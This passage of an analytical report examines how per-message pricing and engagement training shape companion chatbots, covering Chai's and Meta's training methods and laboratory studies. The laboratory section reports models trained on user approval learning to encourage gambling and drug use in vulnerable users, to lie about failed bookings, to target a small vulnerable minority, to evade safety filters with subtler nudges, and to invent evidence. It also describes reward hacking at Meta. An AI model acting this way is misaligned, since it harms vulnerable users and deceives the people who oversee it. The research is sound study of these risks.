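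There is little evidence that workers prolonged calls because they were told to. In a later debate (Hansard, 1992), Lewis read out extracts from a report by a journalist who had worked undercover on a Manchester line. She took about 30 calls in roughly six hours, or one every twelve minutes, while a supervisor shouted at the women to pick up the phones. On her first night she was told to refuse sexual talk, which turned out to be a precaution against journalists. The extracts describe pressure to answer more calls but mention no target for how long a call should last.

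A subscription business provides better evidence that pay shapes what workers say. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, fined Virgin Media £28 million for obstructing customers who wanted to cancel. SCL's *Ofcom fines Virgin Media £28 million* reports that agents repeatedly pressed people to stay, left them on hold and deliberately dropped calls, and that the company's commission scheme had effectively encouraged this. The pressure came when customers tried to cancel, as would be expected of a business that charges a flat subscription.

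Commission affects a call agent much as a reward model affects a chatbot, because a tactic can spread without anyone writing it down. But agents know what they are doing, and they can refuse, get tired, or describe the job to a reporter or a regulator. The journalist in Manchester gave up after four shifts. A chatbot trained on paid minutes would have none of these limits, and it would apply what it had learned to every user at once.

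The early British rules mostly governed which services could operate and who could reach them. From December 1989, live chat services needed an approved code of practice or a specific exemption, a minister said in Hansard (1989). A compensation scheme for chat lines followed, and a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991) shows that it had by then been extended to other live services. Lewis said in 1992 that the scheme had priced group lines out of the market, while one-to-one lines had multiplied in some areas. Both kinds of line had to take part, so group lines probably fared worse because they had more runaway bills to compensate.

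BT later required customers to request a PIN code before they could call adult lines. Fagan reported in The Independent that one company, Chattabox, had cut its staff from 70 to four and blamed BT for the loss of about 3,000 jobs across the industry. Chattabox had reason to exaggerate the damage, but if its account is roughly right, much of its revenue had depended on callers who were not the account holder or who would not ask for the service by name. The rule shrank the business but may not have changed how the remaining workers talked.

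Spending limits bear more directly on metering. Ofcom's *Approval of the PhonepayPlus Code of Practice (thirteenth Edition)* (2015) justified them by the "live and compulsive nature" of some services, which made it hard for callers to keep track of the cost. For more than 16 years, live services had been required to cut callers off at about £30. From July 2015 there were three steps:

- At £15, the service had to remind the caller how much the call had cost.
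- At about £30, the caller had to agree actively to continue.
- At £45, the service had to disconnect the call.

One trade body wanted the reminders to be unobtrusive and to count time instead of money, so that they did not spoil the caller's enjoyment. Ofcom replied that callers needed to know the cost more than the time. Another respondent thought adults should decide what to spend, although 91% of consumers in Ofcom's research welcomed caps. Ofcom was also raising the maximum price from £1.28 to £3 a minute before tax. At the highest rates, a caller would reach the new limit after 12.5 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for the old one. The limit applied to each call, so callers could ring back after reaching it.

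The current rules, set out in Ofcom's *The future regulation of phone-paid services* (2024), took effect in February 2025. Text chat services must notify the user after every £10 spent. A live chat call can cost no more than £40, so past that point it becomes something like a flat-fee call. The service no longer has to disconnect the call at £40, but Ofcom expects most providers to do so because they cannot charge for the rest.

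It is hard to tell whether these limits made operators behave better. Ofcom credits regulation with a large fall in complaints about phone-paid services, but over the same period voice services declined and companies such as Apple and Google took over much of the market. The evidence from signposting services, which give out or connect callers to other organisations' numbers, is more specific. A £40 cap and other new requirements began to apply to them in September 2023, and since then 95% of calls to them have carried a one-off charge of no more than £6. A provider paid that way gains nothing from a longer call. However, Ofcom does not give the share before the cap, so the size of the change is unknown, and these services are not chat lines. Metering made long calls valuable to chat lines, but the evidence that operators deliberately lengthened them is mainly Lewis's description of the recorded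 games.

### Ashley Madison's automated profiles

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, let members search for free but made them pay in credits to send messages or start a chat. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), 15.8 million of the 19 million profiles that Americans had created since 2002 were male, or about five for every female profile.

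The company filled part of the gap with what it called "engager profiles", which its staff built from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for at least a year. In 2014 the site had 28,417 of them, all but three of them female. The company used them to send winks, automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits, and men could not tell them from real women's profiles. According to the complaint, many men paid for full membership to write to or chat with these fake profiles.

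The fake profiles wrote to men who had not yet paid, when answering would cost money, so their main purpose was to sell the first bundle of credits. A message allowance creates a similar incentive. Charging for replies made fake messages profitable, but a dating site that sold monthly subscriptions and blocked replies until the user joined would have had much the same motive. The site also had a shortage of women, and it had little to sell if nobody wrote to the men. The paywall and the shortage together explain the conduct better than the choice of credits over a monthly fee.

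The company stopped using the profiles in the United States in August 2014, more than two years before the case, so the settlement did not end the practice. An Ernst & Young audit confirmed that the profiles had gone, according to Business Insider's *Ashley Madison's parent company settles with FTC for $1.6 million*. In the settlement, the company agreed not to repeat potentially misleading practices but neither admitted nor denied the allegations, Fortune (2016) reported. The settlement was for $17.5 million, but regulators accepted much less because the company could not pay, according to Silicon UK's *Ashley Madison Parent Company Slapped With £1.3m Fine Over Data Breach*. Ruby (2016), which owned the site, put the payment at $1,657,000. That is less than two weeks of the site's estimated American revenue for 2015, and it also settled claims about a huge data breach and a paid deletion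 service that did not delete everything.

Stock messages can attract a man's attention but cannot keep him talking for long. A language model can, so an operator that used one in the same way could profit from every later bundle as well as the first. The evidence would also be harder to see. The FTC could count the fake profiles and describe the messages they sent, but a model's tendency to write at the right moment might exist only in its training. The FTC's legal argument, that men believed they were hearing from real women, may not apply either, because users of a companion app generally know they are talking to software.

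### CarynAI

CarynAI was a voice chatbot sold as a virtual girlfriend at $1 a minute. It imitated Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old influencer with 1.8 million Snapchat followers. A company called Forever Voices built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos and released it on the messaging app Telegram in May 2023. *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI's technology* (Sternlicht, 2023) cites an income statement from Marjorie's manager showing that the chatbot took in $71,610 in its first week. Fortune (2023) reported 1,000 users that week, which works out to about 72 minutes each, or ten minutes a day. Marjorie hoped for $5 million a month from 20,000 regular users, which would require each of them to talk to it for about eight minutes a day, close to the first week's average.

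Centennial World relays one user's report that customers paid for minutes in advance, and that these were used up according to the length of the bot's replies rather than the time spent in the chat. If that is right, the operator earned more when the bot wrote longer replies and nothing while a user sat thinking. Per-message pricing instead rewards short replies that each invite another message. The billing unit therefore affects which habits are worth training into a model, as well as how strong the incentive is.

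CarynAI behaved in ways that probably sold minutes. It repeatedly declared its love, and it joined in sexual conversations when Sternlicht started them, although Marjorie had said it would not. Her team told Fortune that the bot's sexual language had caught them off guard, though they may have had reasons to say so. Nothing suggests that they trained it on revenue, and its design as a loving girlfriend is enough to explain the behaviour. Forever Voices also charged by the minute for chatbots of Steve Jobs and Donald Trump, which Sternlicht describes as closer to party tricks. Since those bots behaved very differently under per-minute pricing, the pricing does not appear to have caused CarynAI's intimacy.

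The price may have had more effect on what the company didn't do. Marjorie said some users spent "hours" with the bot, but the company had no firm plan for overuse. John Meyer, its chief executive, told Sternlicht that when someone reached two hours a day, for which they would pay up to $120, the company "might" start training the AI to slow down a little in subtle ways. Meyer was proposing to limit use by changing the model's behaviour without users noticing. An operator could use the same method to keep users talking, whereas a chat-line manager would have had to tell the staff to do either.

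CarynAI stopped working on 23 October 2023, after police arrested Meyer on suspicion of trying to set fire to his own apartment, according to 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI*. The service had run for less than six months, and neither its price nor a regulator caused the shutdown. Marjorie ended her relationship with the company and promised to continue the project.

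## Operators' own experiments in training for engagement

CarynAI's operator only talked about training a chatbot to change how long people stayed. Chai Research, which runs one of the larger companion apps, and Meta have done it with large numbers of users and published their methods. Chai's main paper, from 2023, describes models that are tiny by current standards, while Meta's appeared in March 2026. Neither company depended on charging by the message, so their results show what engagement training can do but not how much per-message pricing would add.

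### Chai's label for an engaging reply

William Beauchamp, a former algorithmic trader, began building Chai in 2020. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, a podcast interview from early 2025, he recalls that nobody used his first bots, which offered news and recipes. The first to catch on was a therapist bot his sister wrote, which had about 20 users who stayed for an average of 20 minutes. Chai later let users create their own characters, and by the time of the interview it had 1.4 million daily users.

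To make the characters more engaging, Chai wanted a reward model, but paying annotators to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how the company took its labels from users' behaviour instead. Suppose a conversation contains T replies from the chatbot. After reply number i, the user sends T − i more messages. The label for that reply is

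y_i = 1 if T − i ≥ K, and y_i = 0 otherwise,

where the company chooses K. With K = 2, a conversation with ten replies yields eight engaging replies and two unengaging ones.

The last reply in every conversation therefore counts as a failure, even if it is a kind goodnight to someone who needs to sleep. Long conversations also supply far more of the examples, so the reward model learns what engages people mostly from those who talk a lot. With K = 2, a conversation with 250 replies contributes 248 engaging ones, while one with five replies contributes three.

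Chai collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each one it recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether the user asked for a different reply, and any star rating. The reward model, usually a small version of the older language model GPT-2, reads the end of a conversation and estimates the probability that the latest reply is engaging, R(r) = P(y = 1 | r and the conversation so far). The app then uses best-of-N selection to choose the reply r* that the user sees:

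r* = argmax R(r), over r in {r¹, r², …, r^N}.

The chatbot in Chai's tests was a six-billion-parameter model that the company had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

### What the tests found

Chai's quick measure of success was mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. For a set D of conversations C, it is

MCL(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|,

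where |C| is the number of user messages in one conversation. A few extremely long conversations made this average unstable, so the company counted only those of up to 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500. That 1.2% contained at least 3.2 million messages, more than the shorter half put together. Chai's measure ignored these conversations, although an operator that charged by the message would have earned a great deal from them.

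Most tests ran for at least twelve hours and compared random groups of users with and without the reward model. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached about 50% with 24 million examples. Choosing each reply from 16 candidates instead of four added roughly 14% more, but quadrupled the computing needed to write replies. The largest gain the company reports is 70%.

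Chai measured retention in a separate thirty-day test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The test compared three reward models with no reward model. The first predicted whether the user would continue, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and the third whether both would happen. The third raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 30.3%. According to the paper's abstract, the 70% gain in conversation length "translates to" this gain in retention, but the two figures come from different tests. In the group whose retention rose by 30%, conversations were only 17% longer.

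### How close the label is to revenue

Under per-message pricing, the revenue from a user is

revenue = price per message × messages per session × number of sessions.

Chai's label relates to the middle term. If an operator charges 2 cents a message and sets K to 2, the reward model's score estimates the probability that a reply will bring in at least 4 more cents before the user leaves. The label doesn't fully capture revenue, because it treats two further messages the same as 200 and ignores whether the user comes back the next day.

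The thirty-day test shows how much the difference matters. The last column of this table multiplies the two measured changes to approximate the change in revenue from message charges, assuming that the number of sessions rises in proportion to retention.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% | +39% |
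| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% | +29% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% | +52% |

Revenue from a flat subscription depends mainly on retention, so a subscription operator would look at the third column and an operator that charges per message would look at the fourth. Both would choose the reward model that predicts both events. They would differ only in their second choice, since the per-message operator would prefer the model that predicts continuation and the subscription operator the one that predicts acceptance. The combined figures are probably too high, because retention rose less in the early part of the month, and each retention figure has a margin of about plus or minus 4.5 points. Still, the results suggest that an operator can train for long conversations and loyal users at once, and that pricing may affect its choice of label less than the theory implies.

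An operator that charged for every version of a reply would earn less when users accepted the first one, which could have made pricing matter more. Chai Research writes in an undated blog post that users asked for a new version of about 20% of replies. But in the thirty-day test, the reward models cut the regeneration rate by only about 8%, which would remove less than 2% of billable replies, a loss much smaller than the gain from better retention.

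### Chai's prices and its later training

In October 2022, Chai limited users without its premium service to 70 messages a day. Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of exactly 70 messages, from free users who had used their whole allowance on one character. Chai's main commercial reason to lengthen conversations was therefore probably to get more free users to reach the limit. When a free user stopped at the limit, the last reply was also labelled "unengaging", even if the user would gladly have continued.

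It is unclear how much of Chai's income still depends on message counts. AppGoblin's *Chai* lists the Android version in 2026 as having both advertising and in-app purchases. The site also estimates the revenue split between them, but the split is unreliable because the site's estimate of total revenue, about $50,000 a month, is far below the company's own figures. In July 2026, Chai reported revenue of more than $100 million a year in PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), up from the figure of about $22 million that Latent Space had reported in early 2025.

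Chai Research's training methods have become much more powerful. According to a timeline on its website, the company began using reinforcement learning in May 2023 to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". The earlier label had the same aim but was used to choose among the chatbot's replies, while reinforcement learning changed the chatbot itself. The company added further methods in 2024 and 2025, with reported gains in engagement of 20% and 15%. It has since applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the chatbot in the 2023 tests.

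The timeline's entry for November 2025 comes closest to describing training for income. Chai had begun to include larger models in its training research "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime". The next month it put two of them into the app, and Chai says that revenue and screen time each rose by 25%. Per-message pricing would produce equal rises, but so would a larger number of users, and the timeline describes no comparison group. It does show that a companion operator has treated both revenue and time in the app as goals of model training.

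### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. It built the model behind these characters from Llama 3.1, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of that model. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and the following spring.

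Meta put each version through the same cycle. It sampled recent conversations and paid annotators to rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, then trained a reward model on these rankings. Next, it trained the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring replies, then used reinforcement learning. Finally, it ran a seven-day A/B test, typically comparing 10% of users on the new version with another 10% on the old one.

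Two measures decided whether a version had succeeded. Engagement breadth is the share of days in the test on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity per user, leaving out those who were not active at all. The paper gives a user's total number of messages sent as an example of this activity. In symbols, where Y is 1 on a day when the user was active and 0 otherwise, and S is the user's total activity over the week,

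breadth = average of (ΣY ÷ number of days), and depth = ΣS ÷ number of users with S > 0.

Suppose one of three users sends 70 messages over all seven days, another sends ten on a single day, and the third sends none. Breadth is 38% and depth is 40 messages. If the second user sends 30 messages that day instead, depth rises to 50 and breadth stays the same. Under per-message pricing, depth times the price would be the average bill of an active user, so depth, Meta's second measure, is even closer to metered revenue than Chai's label is.

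The table shows how each released version changed the two measures. It also shows the win rate, which is the share of user prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
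| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Breadth and depth each rose in seven of the eight versions, and both rose in six, though several of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Compounded, the eight changes in depth come to an increase of about 74%. That would be the total effect only if each version replaced the one before it and each gain lasted beyond its seven-day test, which the tests were too short to show. Some of the gains also came from new features, such as characters that send pictures without being asked.

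Version 12 is a case of reward hacking. The reward model strongly preferred its replies when the prompts came from real users, but preferred them only 43.7% of the time on Meta's internal test conversations, and users became slightly less active. Meta concluded that it had trained too hard against an unreliable score, and capped the win rate (how often the reward model prefers a new version's replies) at 65%. Meta's figures support that rule only weakly, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% and did very well. The gap between version 12's win rates on user prompts and internal tests was a better warning. Either check protects engagement figures from a faulty reward model, but doesn't help users who would like to chat less.

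Meta also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, much as Chai had done. It used this prediction only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies for the chatbot to imitate, and kept it out of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues judged signals from users too easy to exploit. For example, people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when characters were thanking them or wishing them goodnight, so a model trained on those reactions learned to flatter. Chai's label has the opposite bias, because every goodbye gets a lower score.

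Meta did not bill these chats by the message, so an operator can train for message volume without per-message pricing. This fits the economics of advertising, from which Meta earns most of its income. Talkie also relies mainly on advertising, and users of Talkie and Xingye average more than 70 minutes a day, according to company documents mentioned in IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). The evidence does not include an operator funded entirely by flat subscriptions. If such a company also trained for message counts, that would be better evidence that pricing makes little difference.

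### What the safety checks covered

Meta ran automatic safety classifiers when users created or changed characters, during conversations, and on the data it selected for training. The system blocked prompts and replies that the classifiers flagged as unsafe, and people reviewed characters that had been reported or whose classification was uncertain. Before releasing a version, Meta had testers try to provoke it into breaking the rules. Privacy filters removed identifying information from the training data.

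All of these checks concern the content of a character or a reply, so a thousand harmless messages sent between midnight and dawn would pass every one. Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred partly on wellbeing, but they report no measure of wellbeing, compulsive use, lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down. Their data selection rules include long conversations in the training set partly to keep heavy users, which they call "power user retention".

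Meta also tried to make its characters less preachy, and by one measure the share of replies free of moralising rose from 76% to 95%. Most users presumably welcomed the change. But a suggestion to stop for the night could easily sound preachy, and a company that tracks preachiness but not compulsive use has no way to notice if its training removes such suggestions.

Chai has talked about users' wellbeing more than it has measured it. In its July 2026 PR Newswire release, Chai names users' "long-term wellbeing" as an aim of its safety system, but the work it describes is moderating what users create, testing the system's limits and increasing human oversight. Chai published the release while Apple was reviewing the app, so it had a reason to sound reassuring.

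### Whether longer conversations show a better product

Irvine and colleagues justify their measures by assuming that people who find replies captivating will talk longer and return more often. In a similar argument, Beauchamp told Latent Space that "you can't cheat consumers" because anyone bored with Chai can switch to Character.AI.

Some of the evidence supports him. The reward models that lengthened Chai's conversations also reduced the number of replies that users rejected. Delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, so conversation length responds to ordinary quality of service. At Meta, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the first part of the project. It would be odd to call that manipulation, since the characters behaved more as their creators intended. MiniMax also found that long sessions predicted satisfaction.

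Longer conversations are still not necessarily better ones. In Chai's thirty-day test, the reward model that predicted continuation lengthened conversations most and improved retention least. If length simply reflected quality, the users with the longest conversations should also have been the most likely to come back. In another test, a reward model trained to predict the highest star rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because 84% of ratings were already the highest possible, which left the model little to learn from.

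Retention is a better sign of quality than length, but it has a similar weakness, since people also return to things they wish they used less. Beauchamp, for example, describes watching TikTok and then feeling that he has wasted 40 minutes. He puts the average TikTok session at 70 minutes and a typical Chai session at 90 minutes, with about 150 messages. He believes Chai's users feel no such remorse because they are taking part instead of watching, and he mentions people with depression or eating disorders who say the app helps them.

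He may be right about many of them. But if people can spend over an hour on TikTok and regret it, a long session on Chai does not by itself show that they are glad of it. Allcott and colleagues' estimates for social media suggest that the gap between how long people use a product and how long they want to use it can be large, even for products they value. An operator could measure this by asking a random sample of users the next morning whether they had wanted to stop sooner, and comparing the answers between versions of the model. Neither Chai's paper nor Meta's reports asking this. Engagement training can make people talk more, but without such answers, it is unknown how much of the extra conversation they wanted.

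### Selection without intent

Many operators openly say they want engagement. The developer of a smaller companion app, OpenCharacter, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the impetus was to "just maximise engagement". In a press release carried by WFMJ in June 2025, Chai presented it as a success that its users spent almost three times as long in its app as ChatGPT's users did in theirs. But a company could make its model harder to leave without intending to, if it used A/B tests to decide which versions to release.

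Each new version of a companion model differs from the last in many small ways, some of them unplanned. It might be slightly better at remembering names and slightly more likely to prolong a conversation. If the company releases only versions that improve retention, it keeps whatever raised retention, including the tendency to prolong conversations. After enough rounds, that tendency may become strong even though no engineer asked for it.

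The strength of this effect depends on how many versions compete. Suppose clinginess varies randomly between versions along a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.2 with the measure that decides the test. If a company tests two versions and keeps the better one, the winner will on average be 0.11 standard deviations clingier than a typical version. With 100 versions, the difference rises to 0.5. Both figures are for a test that measures every version perfectly, so real selection would be weaker. Selection also favours useful qualities, often more strongly. An operator that tests a few versions a year would probably see little drift towards clinginess from this effect alone.

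Beauchamp told Latent Space that his team at Chai once struggled to test five models a month and now tests at least 100 a week. Each model goes to about 5,000 users, who rate it, and the company gets results in about three hours instead of thirty days. A three-hour test can show whether people enjoy a model or keep writing to it, but it is too short to show effects that might count against a clingy model, such as users sleeping badly, regretting the time they spent or deleting the app the following week.

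Pricing affects training through the measure an operator uses to choose between versions of its model. Suppose two companies both compare versions by revenue, but one charges per message and the other sells a flat subscription. They could end up with different models even if their engineers ran identical code and never looked at message counts.

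## Laboratory tests of training on user approval

Outsiders cannot see how an operator's replies change when it picks its models by revenue. The live tests at Chai and Meta counted messages and active days but did not measure whether the characters manipulated anyone. Laboratory researchers can read every reply, and because their users are simulated, they can study situations that would be unethical to test on real people. Most of these experiments reward a model for approval, such as a thumbs-up, rather than for messages or money.

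### Four simulated services

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They trained it further in four settings:

- In a therapy app, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or overspending, and wanted encouragement to continue.
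- A booking assistant tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but its booking tool always failed. The user could not see the error.
- A general chatbot advised people who were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- Another chatbot answered political questions from users whose wording gave away their views.

A language model also played the user. It read the conversation and a note on what this user wanted, such as for the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend, and predicted the user's rating from 1 to 10. The researchers weighted each possible rating by its probability and used the average as the reward, so a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gave a reward of 7.4.

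In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations, treated the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. KTO does not require two replies to the same message, so it suits an app where users give a thumbs-up to one reply at a time. They repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

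Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. When a pharmacist was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for gambling, the therapy chatbot said this was "more like a temporary loan". The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk customers out of their trips. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and many more simulated users made those choices. The political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same training.

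Some of these results follow from how the researchers built the settings. In the advice setting, users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments show that training on approval is enough to make a safety-trained model manipulative when manipulation earns approval, but they cannot show how often this happens in real products.

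### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy app's users reward honest advice and varied the share of vulnerable users, who did not. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, much like the memory a companion app keeps. These profiles portrayed vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly.

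The training method helps explain how so few users could have such an effect. In a sample of 160 conversations, 2% of users is about three people. If the model happens to encourage all three and they rate it 9, while nobody else rates it above 8, their conversations will be among the ten positive examples. These 2% of users would then supply 30% of the examples the model learns to imitate.

To see what the model was responding to, the researchers gave one trained version the same message twice, changing only the character traits in the user's profile. The message came from a man three days off methamphetamine who wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week at work. The model told him to take it when the profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when the profile described him as open to other ways of handling stress.

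The model's written reasoning before the harmful reply included the aim to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". The training had never rewarded return visits, even though this sounds like a retention strategy. The researchers had also used an extreme prompt to elicit an explanation of the model's motives, so the sentence may be an after-the-fact justification for a habit the model already had.

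The model learned to target vulnerable users even when their profiles did not describe them as gullible. In one test, vulnerable users were marked only by liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to target them faster than before. In another, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. But half the users in these tests were vulnerable, so the results do not show that a model could find vulnerable users who make up only 2% of the total without a helpful profile. A companion app may supply such a profile, because users tell their companions a great deal about themselves.

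Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way if the model has no information about the person who will judge its reply. MiniMax's annotators offer less protection because they chat with the characters themselves and so reveal some of their tastes.

### Safeguards that made manipulation subtler

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Those tests had already missed most of the problem. In the version with 2% vulnerable users, the trained model scored the same as the original, because general tests rarely contain the cues that set off the targeted behaviour.

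Filtering the training data worked better. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving this model a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Each method reduced harm in some settings, but none was best overall.

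In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer customers away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the destination. The filter was explicitly instructed to treat hiding an error as deception, but it still missed many of these nudges. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained. Meta's safety classifiers also judge content, so they could have the same weakness if engagement training rewards a tactic that looks harmless in any single message.

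### Whether real users reward harmful replies

The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had instructed them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users of Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's view of reality or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a thumbs-up more often than average.

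Users gave ratings well below average to conversations showing that they had acted on Claude's words in ways that did not reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. Approval is therefore a particularly poor safeguard against harms that users do not notice.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to select the best of up to 32 replies did not change the rate of risky replies much, so an operator can weaken the incentive that raw approval creates by choosing its reward model carefully. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. The study covered only Claude, and companion apps may have higher rates because risky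 conversations were more common when people discussed relationships.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models resisted this kind of training better in some settings and worse in others. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and political settings, with half the users rewarding harmful replies. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the other two (+0.81 and +0.72).

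Larger therapy models often earned high ratings in safe ways, such as a better tone or more personal replies. In the other settings, the chatbot had no therapist role to prompt caution and had to infer what users wanted from their writing, which larger models do better. Companion characters usually present themselves as friends or lovers, so the therapy result may not apply to them.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, which compares five replies to the same message. This method mostly reinforces behaviour the model already shows fairly often. Williams and colleagues used KTO to train on the highest- and lowest-rated examples from a large pool, which can reinforce a harmful reply even if it is rare. An operator that trains on the best-rated conversations from a large user base is closer to the setup Williams and colleagues used.

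Although this work appeared in 2026, the models it used date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the DeepSeek model that Chai now trains. The results may not hold for such a model, where the effects could be stronger or weaker.

### Training to win customers and arguments

Other experiments use a reward closer to commercial success by training a model on the text its audience chooses. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with eight billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to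 predict what the audience thought of each version.

The table gives the results for text feedback. "Gain" is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head comparisons with the original. The other figures are the share of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Problem measured | Qwen: gain | Qwen: before → after | Llama: gain | Llama: before → after |
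|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism in elections | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging harm on social media | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten problems became more common, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%.

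Deception and success also did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts became more popular but contained less disinformation. Some of the deception may therefore be a by-product of training rather than the reason the messages won.

El and Zou also checked their simulated users against real people, which is rare. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), and simulated customers preferred them in 55.9%. This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which sales pitches people will like, but it doesn't show whether they can predict how someone will feel after six months with a companion.

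*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from training for persuasion alone. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with four and eight billion parameters to play a prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court, rewarding them for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented claims. When the juror began with only a 10% belief in guilt, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps.

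Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward did not depend on whether a model had made things up. The models failed to identify some of their inventions as false, so not all the inventions were deliberate. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a small number of honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. An operator could penalise guilt-tripping or false urgency in the same way, if it were willing to lose some of the messages those tactics bring in.

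### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

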